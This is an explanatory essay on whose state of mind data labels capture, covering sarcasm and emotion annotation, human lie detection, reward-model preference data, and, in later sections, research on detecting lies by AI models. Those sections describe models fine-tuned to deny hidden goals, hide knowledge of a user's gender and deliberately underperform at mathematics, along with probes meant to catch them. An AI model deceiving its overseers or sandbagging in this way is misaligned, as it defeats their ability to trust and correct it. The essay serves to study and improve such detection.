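The laboratory study of faces used first-party labels, since participants reported their own politics in a questionnaire. Datasets of emotion and sarcasm in text mostly contain third-party labels. Paid annotators read a stranger's post and judge what the writer feels or means, inferring whatever the text leaves out.

A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the annotators' inference. Suppose a hundred office workers type "Great, another meeting", and sixty are annoyed while forty are pleased. If nine in ten annotators read the message as annoyed, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "annoyed" a probability of 0.9. If the developer keeps only the majority vote, it is lowest at a probability of 1. Hiring more annotators makes the estimate of 0.9 more precise but does not move it towards 0.6, the share of writers who are annoyed.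 As in the dialect example, a test set that the same annotators labelled would not reveal this gap.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Measuring this gap requires labels from both writers and readers. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to make the same point without sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy call sarcasm that the writer meant "intended" and sarcasm that readers see "perceived". To measure perceived sarcasm, they had three annotators label each tweet in a subset and took the majority vote.

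| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The annotators' vote matched the author on 83% of the tweets, but calling every tweet non-sarcastic would have matched on 81%. Two other measures are more informative when one answer is much more common. F1 combines precision, the share of tweets called sarcastic that the author meant that way (61 of 111, or 0.55), with recall, the share of sarcastic tweets that the annotators found (61 of 87, or 0.70):

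F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.62

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance if each side had assigned its labels at random but at the same rates:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.834 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660) ≈ 0.51

Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.39, so their vote agreed with the author better than they agreed with each other. Some individual mistakes probably cancelled out in the vote.

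The sarcasm detectors of the time did much worse. The best one reached an F1 of 0.364 on the authors' labels, although the same kinds of network had scored up to 0.874 on older datasets. The score dropped partly because sarcasm is rare in the new data. Calling every tweet in the table sarcastic gives an F1 of 0.32, so the networks had learned very little about what authors intended. The annotators' F1 of 0.62 shows that the tweets contained more information than these networks extracted, so facts missing from the text explain only part of the networks' failure.

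An earlier paper, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), tested whether facts about the author would help. The researchers gave networks an author's past tweets but not the tweet to be classified. On a dataset labelled by the author's own hashtags, such as #sarcasm, the best of these networks reached an F1 of 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a network that read only the tweet. On a dataset labelled by annotators, none of them exceeded 0.546. When the researchers relabelled this second dataset by hashtag, the best score rose to 0.827.

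One would expect this pattern if the annotators' labels depend on the tweet while the author's intention also depends on the author. But the relabelling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators judged only 27% of the 701 tweets sarcastic, while 58% carried a sarcasm hashtag, and F1 tends to rise when the class is more common. Hashtags are also a proxy for intention, since someone can use #sarcasm to complain about sarcasm.

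### Emotions in 729 social media posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, made the same comparison for emotions. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted screenshots of 729 of their own posts and marked every emotion they believed each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same screenshot. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post.

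The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels. The table gives averages over all the emotions, and the last column shows F1 after they merged the 28 labels into seven broad categories.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographically similar people | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Demographically dissimilar people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
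| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Kappa for individual emotions ranged from about 0 to 0.45. Combining the emotions into seven broad groups improved agreement, so some of the errors were confusions between similar emotions such as joy and excitement. Even then, annotators often picked a different kind of emotion from the one the writer had marked.

The models' advantage over people came from recall. They tended to select more emotions per post, so they found more of the ones the author had chosen, but their precision was no better than that of the similar annotators. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race had a statistically significant but very small effect on their scores.

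Annotators did best when the wording was explicit, for example when a joyful post contained the word "happy". They did badly on a post that read "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other difficult posts came from Reddit discussions, and the annotators could not see the rest of the conversation.

First-party labels also have problems. Two of the researchers checked the authors' labels against the posts, with a third settling disagreements, and judged that the content could not justify 9.2% of the labels. They kept these labels because an outsider cannot tell whether such a label misreports the author's feelings. The instructions also asked which emotions the post expressed, which is not quite the same as what the author felt, so some of the mismatch may come from authors and annotators reading the question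 differently. More than half of the posts included images, so the scores do not measure how well people read text alone.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar mismatch in customer service chats. It compared participants' reports of their own emotions with labels from three outside annotators. Agreement averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators sometimes labeled messages neutral when the customer had reported annoyance, a mistake that could cause a company to miss unhappy customers.

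### Agreement without validity

Developers often judge the quality of their labels by how much annotators agree. High agreement shows that a labelling procedure is reliable, meaning that different annotators give similar answers. It does not show that the labels are valid, because annotators can agree on an answer that does not match what the label is meant to measure.

For a given emotion, the five models in Li and colleagues' study agreed unanimously on whether it was present or absent in an average of 84% of posts, compared with 70% for the human annotators. This is partly because six people have more chances to disagree than five models. Much of the agreement also consists of everyone leaving the same rare emotion unticked. For example, the posts' authors chose "neutral" for 6.3% of the posts, or about 46, while the models' majority vote chose it for only 0.1%, or about one. The models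 therefore agreed with one another on these posts but disagreed with nearly all the authors.

Models also often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

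*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how little a panel gains when its members share biases. If k evaluators have biases with a correlation of ρ, the panel removes bias about as well as this number of independent evaluators:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Twelve evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent evaluators. Averaging their answers still cancels each evaluator's random noise, so the panel is more consistent than one member but almost as biased. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models judging how pairs of sentences relate. It averaged 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

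These experiments could count shared errors because they had an answer key. A dataset of emotions labelled only by third parties has none.

### Item difficulty, annotator tendency and situational noise

Disagreement can still reveal something about how labels go wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychological testing that treats each label as an imperfect measurement:

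Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ_j is the true label. The other three terms are sources of error. β_j is the item's difficulty, which may come from ambiguous wording. ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as being quick to see offence, and is unrelated to the correlation ρ in the formula for panels. σ_ijt is situational noise, from causes such as tiredness. Because labels are categories rather than numbers, the sum stands for an underlying tendency that sets the probability of a correct answer.

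The researchers tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. Chew and colleagues defined the true label as the one that received the most approval in this second round.

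All three sources of error appeared in the data. The odds of an error roughly doubled when an item was one standard deviation harder than average. They rose by a factor of 1.35 when the annotator was one standard deviation more error-prone than average, and by 1.25 for the same increase in the situational term. Items for which the annotators accepted more than one answer had about nine times the odds of error. This result is partly circular, because the annotators' own judgements determined which items counted as ambiguous.

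The evidence for situational noise is the weakest. The two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same annotation, one of which also took the explanation into account. Nobody labelled the same item again on a different day, so the test could not show whether tiredness or distraction changed anyone's answers. The estimate of annotator tendency is also limited, because it is based on only four people.

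Chew and colleagues extended the model to cases where annotators may hold different but defensible views, by giving each annotator their own true label for each item. They counted an error only when an annotator later rejected their own explanation. Error rates measured this way varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. The researchers concluded that disagreement in this dataset reflected stable differences in interpretation more than random mistakes.

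The method cannot detect a wrong inference that all the annotators share. If all four read a sincere post as sarcastic, the analysis treats "sarcastic" as the true label and records no errors. If three of them make this mistake, it records one error, by the annotator who was right. More annotators would not help, because μ_j and β_j in the equation affect every label for an item equally. Only their sum can be estimated from the labels, so a shared mistake could belong to either term.

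*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about panels of AI judges, whose scores and disagreements cannot identify a shared error without an outside reference or extra assumptions. Consensus may be a reasonable reference for pairs of sentences, because the annotators can see both sentences, but a writer's feelings require a different reference. Oprea and Magdy could count the 26 sarcastic tweets that their annotators missed only because they had asked the people who wrote them.

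### Models that recognise who wrote the examples

When annotators write a dataset's examples as well as choosing the labels, their habits of phrasing also become part of the input, and a model can learn which habits go with which answers. This is an artifact, a regularity that comes from how the data were made.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such artifacts in three datasets with BERT, an early language model. Two of the datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions, and the third, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences like those Chew and colleagues used. Adding the annotator's identity to each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance.

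BERT could also often identify an example's writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 in MNLI, which had many more writers.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. The results on the other two datasets were mixed, and some new writers may have written harder questions. To check this, they moved up to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in both question datasets, so difficulty could not have been the main problem. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

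Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and test data. This exposes habits peculiar to one writer, but detecting wording habits that many annotators share requires other checks, such as testing models given only the second sentence of each pair. Using separate annotators also doesn't address misreadings that both groups share.

### When the reader's impression is the right target

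Third-party labels are sometimes what a developer needs. The goal of a 2025 emotion-detection competition was to predict which emotions most readers would infer from a text. The task did not concern the speaker's true emotions, as Morozov, Mogilevskii and Shirnin (2025) explain in *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11*. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, likewise does not claim to cover what speakers truly felt. When the target is what readers infer, annotators' judgements are direct evidence, and a model that predicts them well is doing what its developers intended.

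The choice depends on whose state of mind matters for the decision. Someone who wants to know how a draft email will come across needs the reader's impression, even if the reader misjudges the writer. Oprea and Magdy recommend perceived sarcasm for detecting hate speech and intended sarcasm for finding out people's opinions. A remark can hurt the people who read it whatever its author meant, so a platform that wants to limit that harm has good reason to ask readers. An annotator who reports being offended is giving a first-party label, because the offence is their own.

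The annotators must then resemble the readers whose reactions matter. In a study that Oprea and Magdy describe, annotators in India relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled for sarcasm. Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. People outside a targeted group may similarly misjudge whether a remark offends the group's members. Averaging labels can also hide a minority's reaction, so a developer may need to keep each group's labels separate.

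A perceived-emotion model is misleading when someone treats its output as a fact about the writer. A counselling chatbot has to respond to a user's actual distress, including distress that most readers would miss. Similarly, a platform that punishes people for malice rather than for the effect of their words needs to know what they intended. Third-party labels are especially unsuitable for sincerity, because readers judge successful liars to be sincere.

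## Detecting lies from text

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) labels deception in writing by asking the writers what they believed, rather than relying on readers' judgements. It counts a text as deceptive if its author argues for something they do not believe, whether or not it is true. There is no agreed definition of lying, and many definitions also require an intention to mislead. The study's instructions supplied that intention by requiring participants to convince a reader.

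One of the topics was camels, whose humps contain fat, although many people think they contain water.

| Claim | Writer believes it | Writer does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Camels store fat in their humps | Sincere and correct | Deceptive but correct |
| Camels store water in their humps | Sincere but mistaken | Deceptive and false |

The English data include all four kinds of text. A fact-checker can tell the rows of the table apart but not the columns, because the columns depend on what the writer believed. That belief is a hidden variable, like the intent behind the question about the lock.

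### Recording what writers believed

The researchers' dataset, DEFABEL, has three parts. For the first, in German, they chose 50 questions about common misconceptions and asked 161 people how far they agreed with statements based on them. They kept the 30 statements that divided opinion most, because if nearly everyone had believed the true version, a model could have predicted sincerity by checking facts. Participants then wrote short arguments for assigned statements, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and afterwards reported whether they believed the statements. This produced 1,031 texts, 62% of them deceptive.

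Asking writers what they believe only after they have written can cause insincere text to be labelled sincere. People who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it, because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and think another. Someone who wrote insincerely about watermelon seeds might have come to believe their own claim by the time they answered the question.

For the other two parts, one in German and one in English, the researchers recorded beliefs before and after writing. Each participant saw ten statements in five opposing pairs, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. After removing invalid responses, the researchers had 484 sincere and 484 deceptive texts in German, and 402 of each in English. Because every writer contributed one sincere and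 one deceptive text on the same topic, a model cannot predict the label by recognising the writer or the topic.

### Linguistic cues and classifiers

Psychologists have proposed many signs of lying in language. Lying takes effort, so liars may write shorter and simpler texts. They may avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie, and they may give fewer details of time and place because they have no real memory to draw on. Velutharambath and colleagues measured such cues with word-counting software, readability formulas and similar tools, and correlated each one with the deception label. After they corrected for testing many cues at once, no correlation was statistically significant in any part of DEFABEL.

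In four older English datasets, some cues correlated significantly with deception, but the strongest correlations were only about 0.3 and the direction sometimes changed. For example, a high score for "authentic" language correlated with sincerity when people wrote about their opinions, but with deception when they wrote everyday factual statements or described their plans for the week.

The researchers also trained classifiers and tested them on topics that were not in the training data. One of the older datasets, DecOp, contains arguments for and against the writers' own views on issues such as abortion and euthanasia. On DecOp, a fine-tuned language model and classifiers based on linguistic cues reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8, averaged over the two classes. Random guessing gives about 0.5. The same methods scored close to 0.5 on the later parts of DEFABEL and worse than random guessing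 on the first part.

### What language models judged instead

Velutharambath and colleagues also gave the texts to general-purpose language models without training them for the task. The researchers told the models that an author might hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy. The models still classified most DEFABEL texts as truthful.

To find out why, the researchers grouped the short reasons that one model, Mistral-7B, gave for its wrong verdicts. It often accepted deceptive texts because the claims seemed accurate or because the writer expressed a personal conviction. When it called a sincere text deceptive, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. One participant who believed that camels store water wrote a correct explanation of why they store fat, and the model judged it sincere, citing "accurate information". The model also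 accepted a sincere text claiming that the humps hold water, so it did not check facts reliably. A model's stated reason may differ from what produced its verdict, but these reasons fit the pattern of errors.

Telling the smaller models to reason step by step made them label more texts deceptive without making them much more accurate. The best scores on DEFABEL were between 0.53 and 0.57, except for a 0.73 that one model got largely by labeling every text deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did not do substantially better. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. A newer one might detect subtler differences in wording, but it would still have to infer the writer's belief from the text.

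An independent fact can help show whether a report is a lie when the text alone cannot, but models do not always use it well. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) built a game in which a scorekeeper's reports can suddenly reverse, either because the payouts have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started lying. The reports are identical in both cases, but one verified result is enough to tell which happened. Without that result, the language model Qwen2.5-72B called the scorekeeper a liar every time the reports reversed. With it, the model caught every liar, but it also called honest scorekeepers liars 38% of the time in games where nothing had changed. The model had to answer with a single letter, so it might do better with room to reason.

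### Low stakes, sample size and earlier successes

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes may be due more to artifacts of data collection than to general signs of deception. Their evidence is limited, partly because participants had little to lose. The researchers promised a small bonus for convincing arguments, which they then paid to everyone, and in the later studies they told participants that their texts would appear in a public forum. Someone lying to the police has far more reason to be afraid, and that fear might show in their language. The researchers accept that their findings may not extend to such cases. They also suggest that persuasive writing hides insincerity, since a participant who argues the other side on request is doing much the same thing as a debater.

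Data from higher-stakes situations often have less certain labels. Velutharambath and colleagues describe a dataset of court trial videos, labelled as deceptive or truthful based on the evidence and the verdict. If the jury believed a liar, the label may be wrong.

Sample size also affects which correlations are significant. If the researchers tested 100 cues, a correlation would have to reach about 0.12 to be significant among the 804 English texts in DEFABEL, but only about 0.04 among the 7,168 texts in the largest older dataset. Some of the older dataset's correlations were significant even though they were about as weak as DEFABEL's, so the DEFABEL results don't rule out small effects. But a cue with a correlation of 0.12 would classify only about 55% of texts correctly if its values were normally distributed, so any cue the study missed is probably of little use by itself.

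A classifier could still be useful if it combined several weak cues, but a few hundred training texts may be too few to learn how. Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because classifiers did clearly better on another older dataset of opinions, which has 1,200 texts, not many more than the first part of DEFABEL. Comparing each person's two texts in the later parts would be a more sensitive analysis, since it would cancel out differences in individual style. Some participants may also have used AI to write their arguments, despite the researchers' checks, which would make any personal signs of insincerity harder to detect.

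Some of the studies that report success share the flaw of the mugshot studies. In some, researchers collected truthful reviews from real customers and paid other people to write fake ones, so a classifier may only be distinguishing the two groups of writers. Another study labelled real memories as truthful and imagined stories as deceptive. A classifier that separates these has learned how invented stories differ from remembered ones, but invention is only one part of lying.

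DecOp is harder to dismiss because its classifiers worked on new topics, so they had learned something about how people in that study wrote when they argued against their own views. Truthful texts tended to be longer and to use "I" more often. These differences could be a real sign of insincerity on moral questions, where people have more to say for their own side, rather than an accident of data collection. DecOp and DEFABEL differ both in subject matter and in whether writers had to be persuasive, so we can't tell which difference removed the cues. The results give good reason to doubt that any one set of cues works everywhere, but they do not show that lies are undetectable in every kind of writing.

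### Why lies by AI models are hard to label

Researchers also build lie detectors for language models, whose beliefs are even harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception. By this they mean systematic attempts to cause false beliefs in someone to bring about some outcome. Applying the label requires claims about what a model believes and is trying to achieve.

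Some misleading behaviour may be only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned to associate the name with wrong answers, without trying to influence what Alice believes. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation, for example by making the other person visibly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

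Role-play causes a second difficulty. In one example from MASK, an honesty test, the model is told that it is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a fictional scene in which the agent snapped to attention and assured the president that all was well. MASK would label this dishonest, but an author who writes a character's lie is not lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

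Instructions may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, models given personas from MASK almost always dropped them when asked to stop role-playing. If the instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie.

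One response is to ignore intention and look only for statements that the model believes to be false. This covers more cases and makes examples easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They can try to train a known belief into a model, but then they have to check whether the model actually holds it. They can also take labels from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception, but a model can deceive without writing one, and this method labels those cases as honest.

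Smith and colleagues treat a system as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. This works for animals because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably does not know there is food in it. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the aims, so several combinations may explain the same behaviour. In a conversation, the model also produces only words, so there are no separate actions to compare them with. Smith and colleagues do not regard the problem as insoluble, and they are more hopeful about models that act, such as coding agents, because their actions can contradict what they say.

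### Different definitions, different labels

Later studies use different tests of what a model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its main labels from the Liars' Bench dataset, in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead compare each statement with what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By their definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it says that the Moon landing was filmed on a set. They chose this rule because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. The rule makes labelling easier, but it classes as lies some statements that Smith and colleagues would regard as fiction.

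The way researchers produce the examples can also create artifacts. Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Developers often train them on honest answers given under one instruction and false answers given under another, so a probe can score well by detecting which instruction was given. To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

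Some probes may have been detecting disobedience instead of lies, because a model trained to be honest usually disobeys its training when it lies. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appeared in round brackets, as "(13)", and the false one in square brackets, as "[11]". A probe that reacts to disobedience would flag the true answer because it broke the bracket instruction. Two similar tests checked whether probes were reacting to how unlikely the model was to produce a statement, or to whether its character believed the statement. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on data that included true answers that broke instructions, passed them all, so the earlier failures came at least partly from the training data.

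### Models trained to lie

To produce lies for testing, researchers can instruct a model to lie or fine-tune it to have a hidden trait and deny it, such as knowing a secret word or doing badly at certain tests on purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of these fine-tuned models and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It could have come to believe the claim, or it could have learned to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false.

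Asking a model directly about its aims or training may not produce a reliable answer. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these models, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and training. Even before any special training, it falsely confessed in four of its answers, including to having a hidden objective. The researchers also checked part of Liars' Bench in which a model may give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. An AI checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. If the key is wrong, a correct answer can be labelled a lie.

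To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some hid that they knew the user's gender, some made up academic citations, and others deliberately did badly at mathematics in English. In one example, a model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it in its answer. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the model's belief.

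Because the training examples included such reasoning, a model might have learned to write it without holding the belief. The researchers therefore looked for the belief in tasks that didn't ask about it. For example, one model translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the verb form for a female speaker. On such tasks, the models that hid the user's gender behaved as intended 60% of the time for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. The models that did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. The tasks did not strictly require the belief, so even a model that held it firmly might score below 100%.

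Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors. The Apollo probe uses the model's internal activity during the answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe uses its activity while it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judges the written reasoning and the answer. The table gives median results for the first three on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies by the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so chance is 0.5.

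| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. The AUCs suggest that the two probes' scores retained more information than their balanced accuracy implies, but the cut-offs the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers well.

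The difference between prompting and training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers instructed an original Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already scored close to chance, so they detect this kind of lie poorly whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so its lower score on the trained ones appears to come from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might have made the lies harder to detect, or produced some denials that were not lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that some of their labels may still be wrong, in which case even a perfect detector would score below 1.

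### The circularity of verifying a belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies. To identify a lie, they have to know that the model believes the opposite, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that an existing method has caught.

A judge's score can be inflated if researchers select lies using the same evidence the judge uses to detect them. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals its true belief in 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 54 of those 60 but only 4 of the other 40, or 58% overall. If the researchers keep only the lies they can verify from the reasoning, they exclude the other 40, and the judge appears to catch 90%. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's score of 0.82 is partly inflated in this way, because they used the reasoning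 both to select the lies and to detect them.

The effect on the other three detectors is less clear. Lies that are visible in the reasoning may also be easier to find in other ways, which would make these detectors' low scores more discouraging. But if the reasoning sometimes misrepresents what the model believes, some of the detectors' apparent errors are errors in the labels.

It helps to verify the belief with evidence that the detector never sees. DEFABEL did this by asking people for their beliefs before they wrote. The French translation is a comparable check for a model, but it only shows that the model used the belief while translating, and the belief might be absent when the model later denies it. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief at that moment, so they need evidence that the belief carries over from the translation to the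 denial.

How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. A developer who wants an extra warning sign of bad behaviour can judge a detector by how often it helps to find such behaviour, even if it detects only something correlated with lying. But a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" depends directly on the belief labels. Cooney and colleagues consider the first use plausible with current detectors and the second far out of reach.

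### The same denial from two models

More recent work achieves much higher scores on trained lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations, about half of which contain a falsehood that contradicts something stated earlier. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model then says that it passed, the label can be determined from the conversation. In other cases, they infer that a model believes something if it says so once an incentive to say otherwise is removed, or if it went through training in which it could succeed only by learning the fact.

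They then compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so the same denial was a lie from that model and true from the other. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, nothing in the text distinguished the lies from the honest denials. A probe reading internal activity distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995, and at a fixed cut-off it caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found detectors weak. The earlier low scores therefore probably reflect limits of the detectors more than limits of the information in a model's internal activity.

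The lock question is worded the same way in both cases, but the probe's input differs between them. The probe also learned from other conversations, not from these two models, so it could not have memorised which one was the liar.

However, the goal was familiar to the lying model from its training and unfamiliar to the honest one, so a high probe score could reflect either the lie or that familiarity. To separate these explanations, it would help to test the probe on a model that has the goal and openly admits it, because the goal would be just as familiar but the statement would be true.

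## Reward models and information missing from preference data

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Each label records only a rater's choice, but it is usually meant to measure something broader, such as how good the response is. The reward model may lack information that the rater had, and the rater may not see everything the chatbot did.

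### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score, r, and sets the probability that a rater chooses response a over response b to

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The predicted probability that a rater chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of log 3, or about 1.1, gives 75%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded choices. If 75% of raters choose a over b, and there are no other responses, a's score ends up about 1.1 above b's.

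The formula assumes that each response has a single value and that raters disagree only because they are inconsistent. But the 25% who chose b may want something different from everyone else, and the fitted scores would be the same either way.

### When raters want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater received. In the paper's main example, a company asks users of a college admissions chatbot which responses they prefer. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps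 most users slightly but harms poorer users a great deal.

Suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B explains it, with these invented values:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

On average, B is much more valuable. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so its fitted score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters reported only which response they preferred, so the data doesn't show that the minority valued B at 10. If they had valued it at 0.5 instead, A would have had the higher average, but the recorded choices would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from such choices, even with unlimited comparisons.

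The theorem states that, with more than two responses, the learned scores rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the responses in the set. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

The proof uses the fact that the loss has zero slope at its minimum. Setting the slope for each score to zero gives

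sum of a's predicted win rates = sum of a's actual win rates

Both sums run over all responses, and response a counts as beating itself half the time. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent. Of two responses, the one that wins more often in the data must therefore have the higher score. The theorem still holds with the small penalty for extreme scores that many developers add.

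The learned order of two responses can therefore depend on what else the raters compared. Suppose the raters also compare a response C, which the 60% who prefer A rank last and the 40% who prefer B rank between B and A. A still wins 60% of the time against each of the others. B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B now has the higher score even though no rater's preference between A and B has changed. A's supporters could reverse the result by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting.

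The learned ranking generally still matches the ranking by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response independently. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because income affects the value of one response far more than the other. The company could instead ask for numerical ratings and fit them with squared error, which recovers the average. That would give more weight to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

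### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version it outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and the probability of choosing a over b becomes

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

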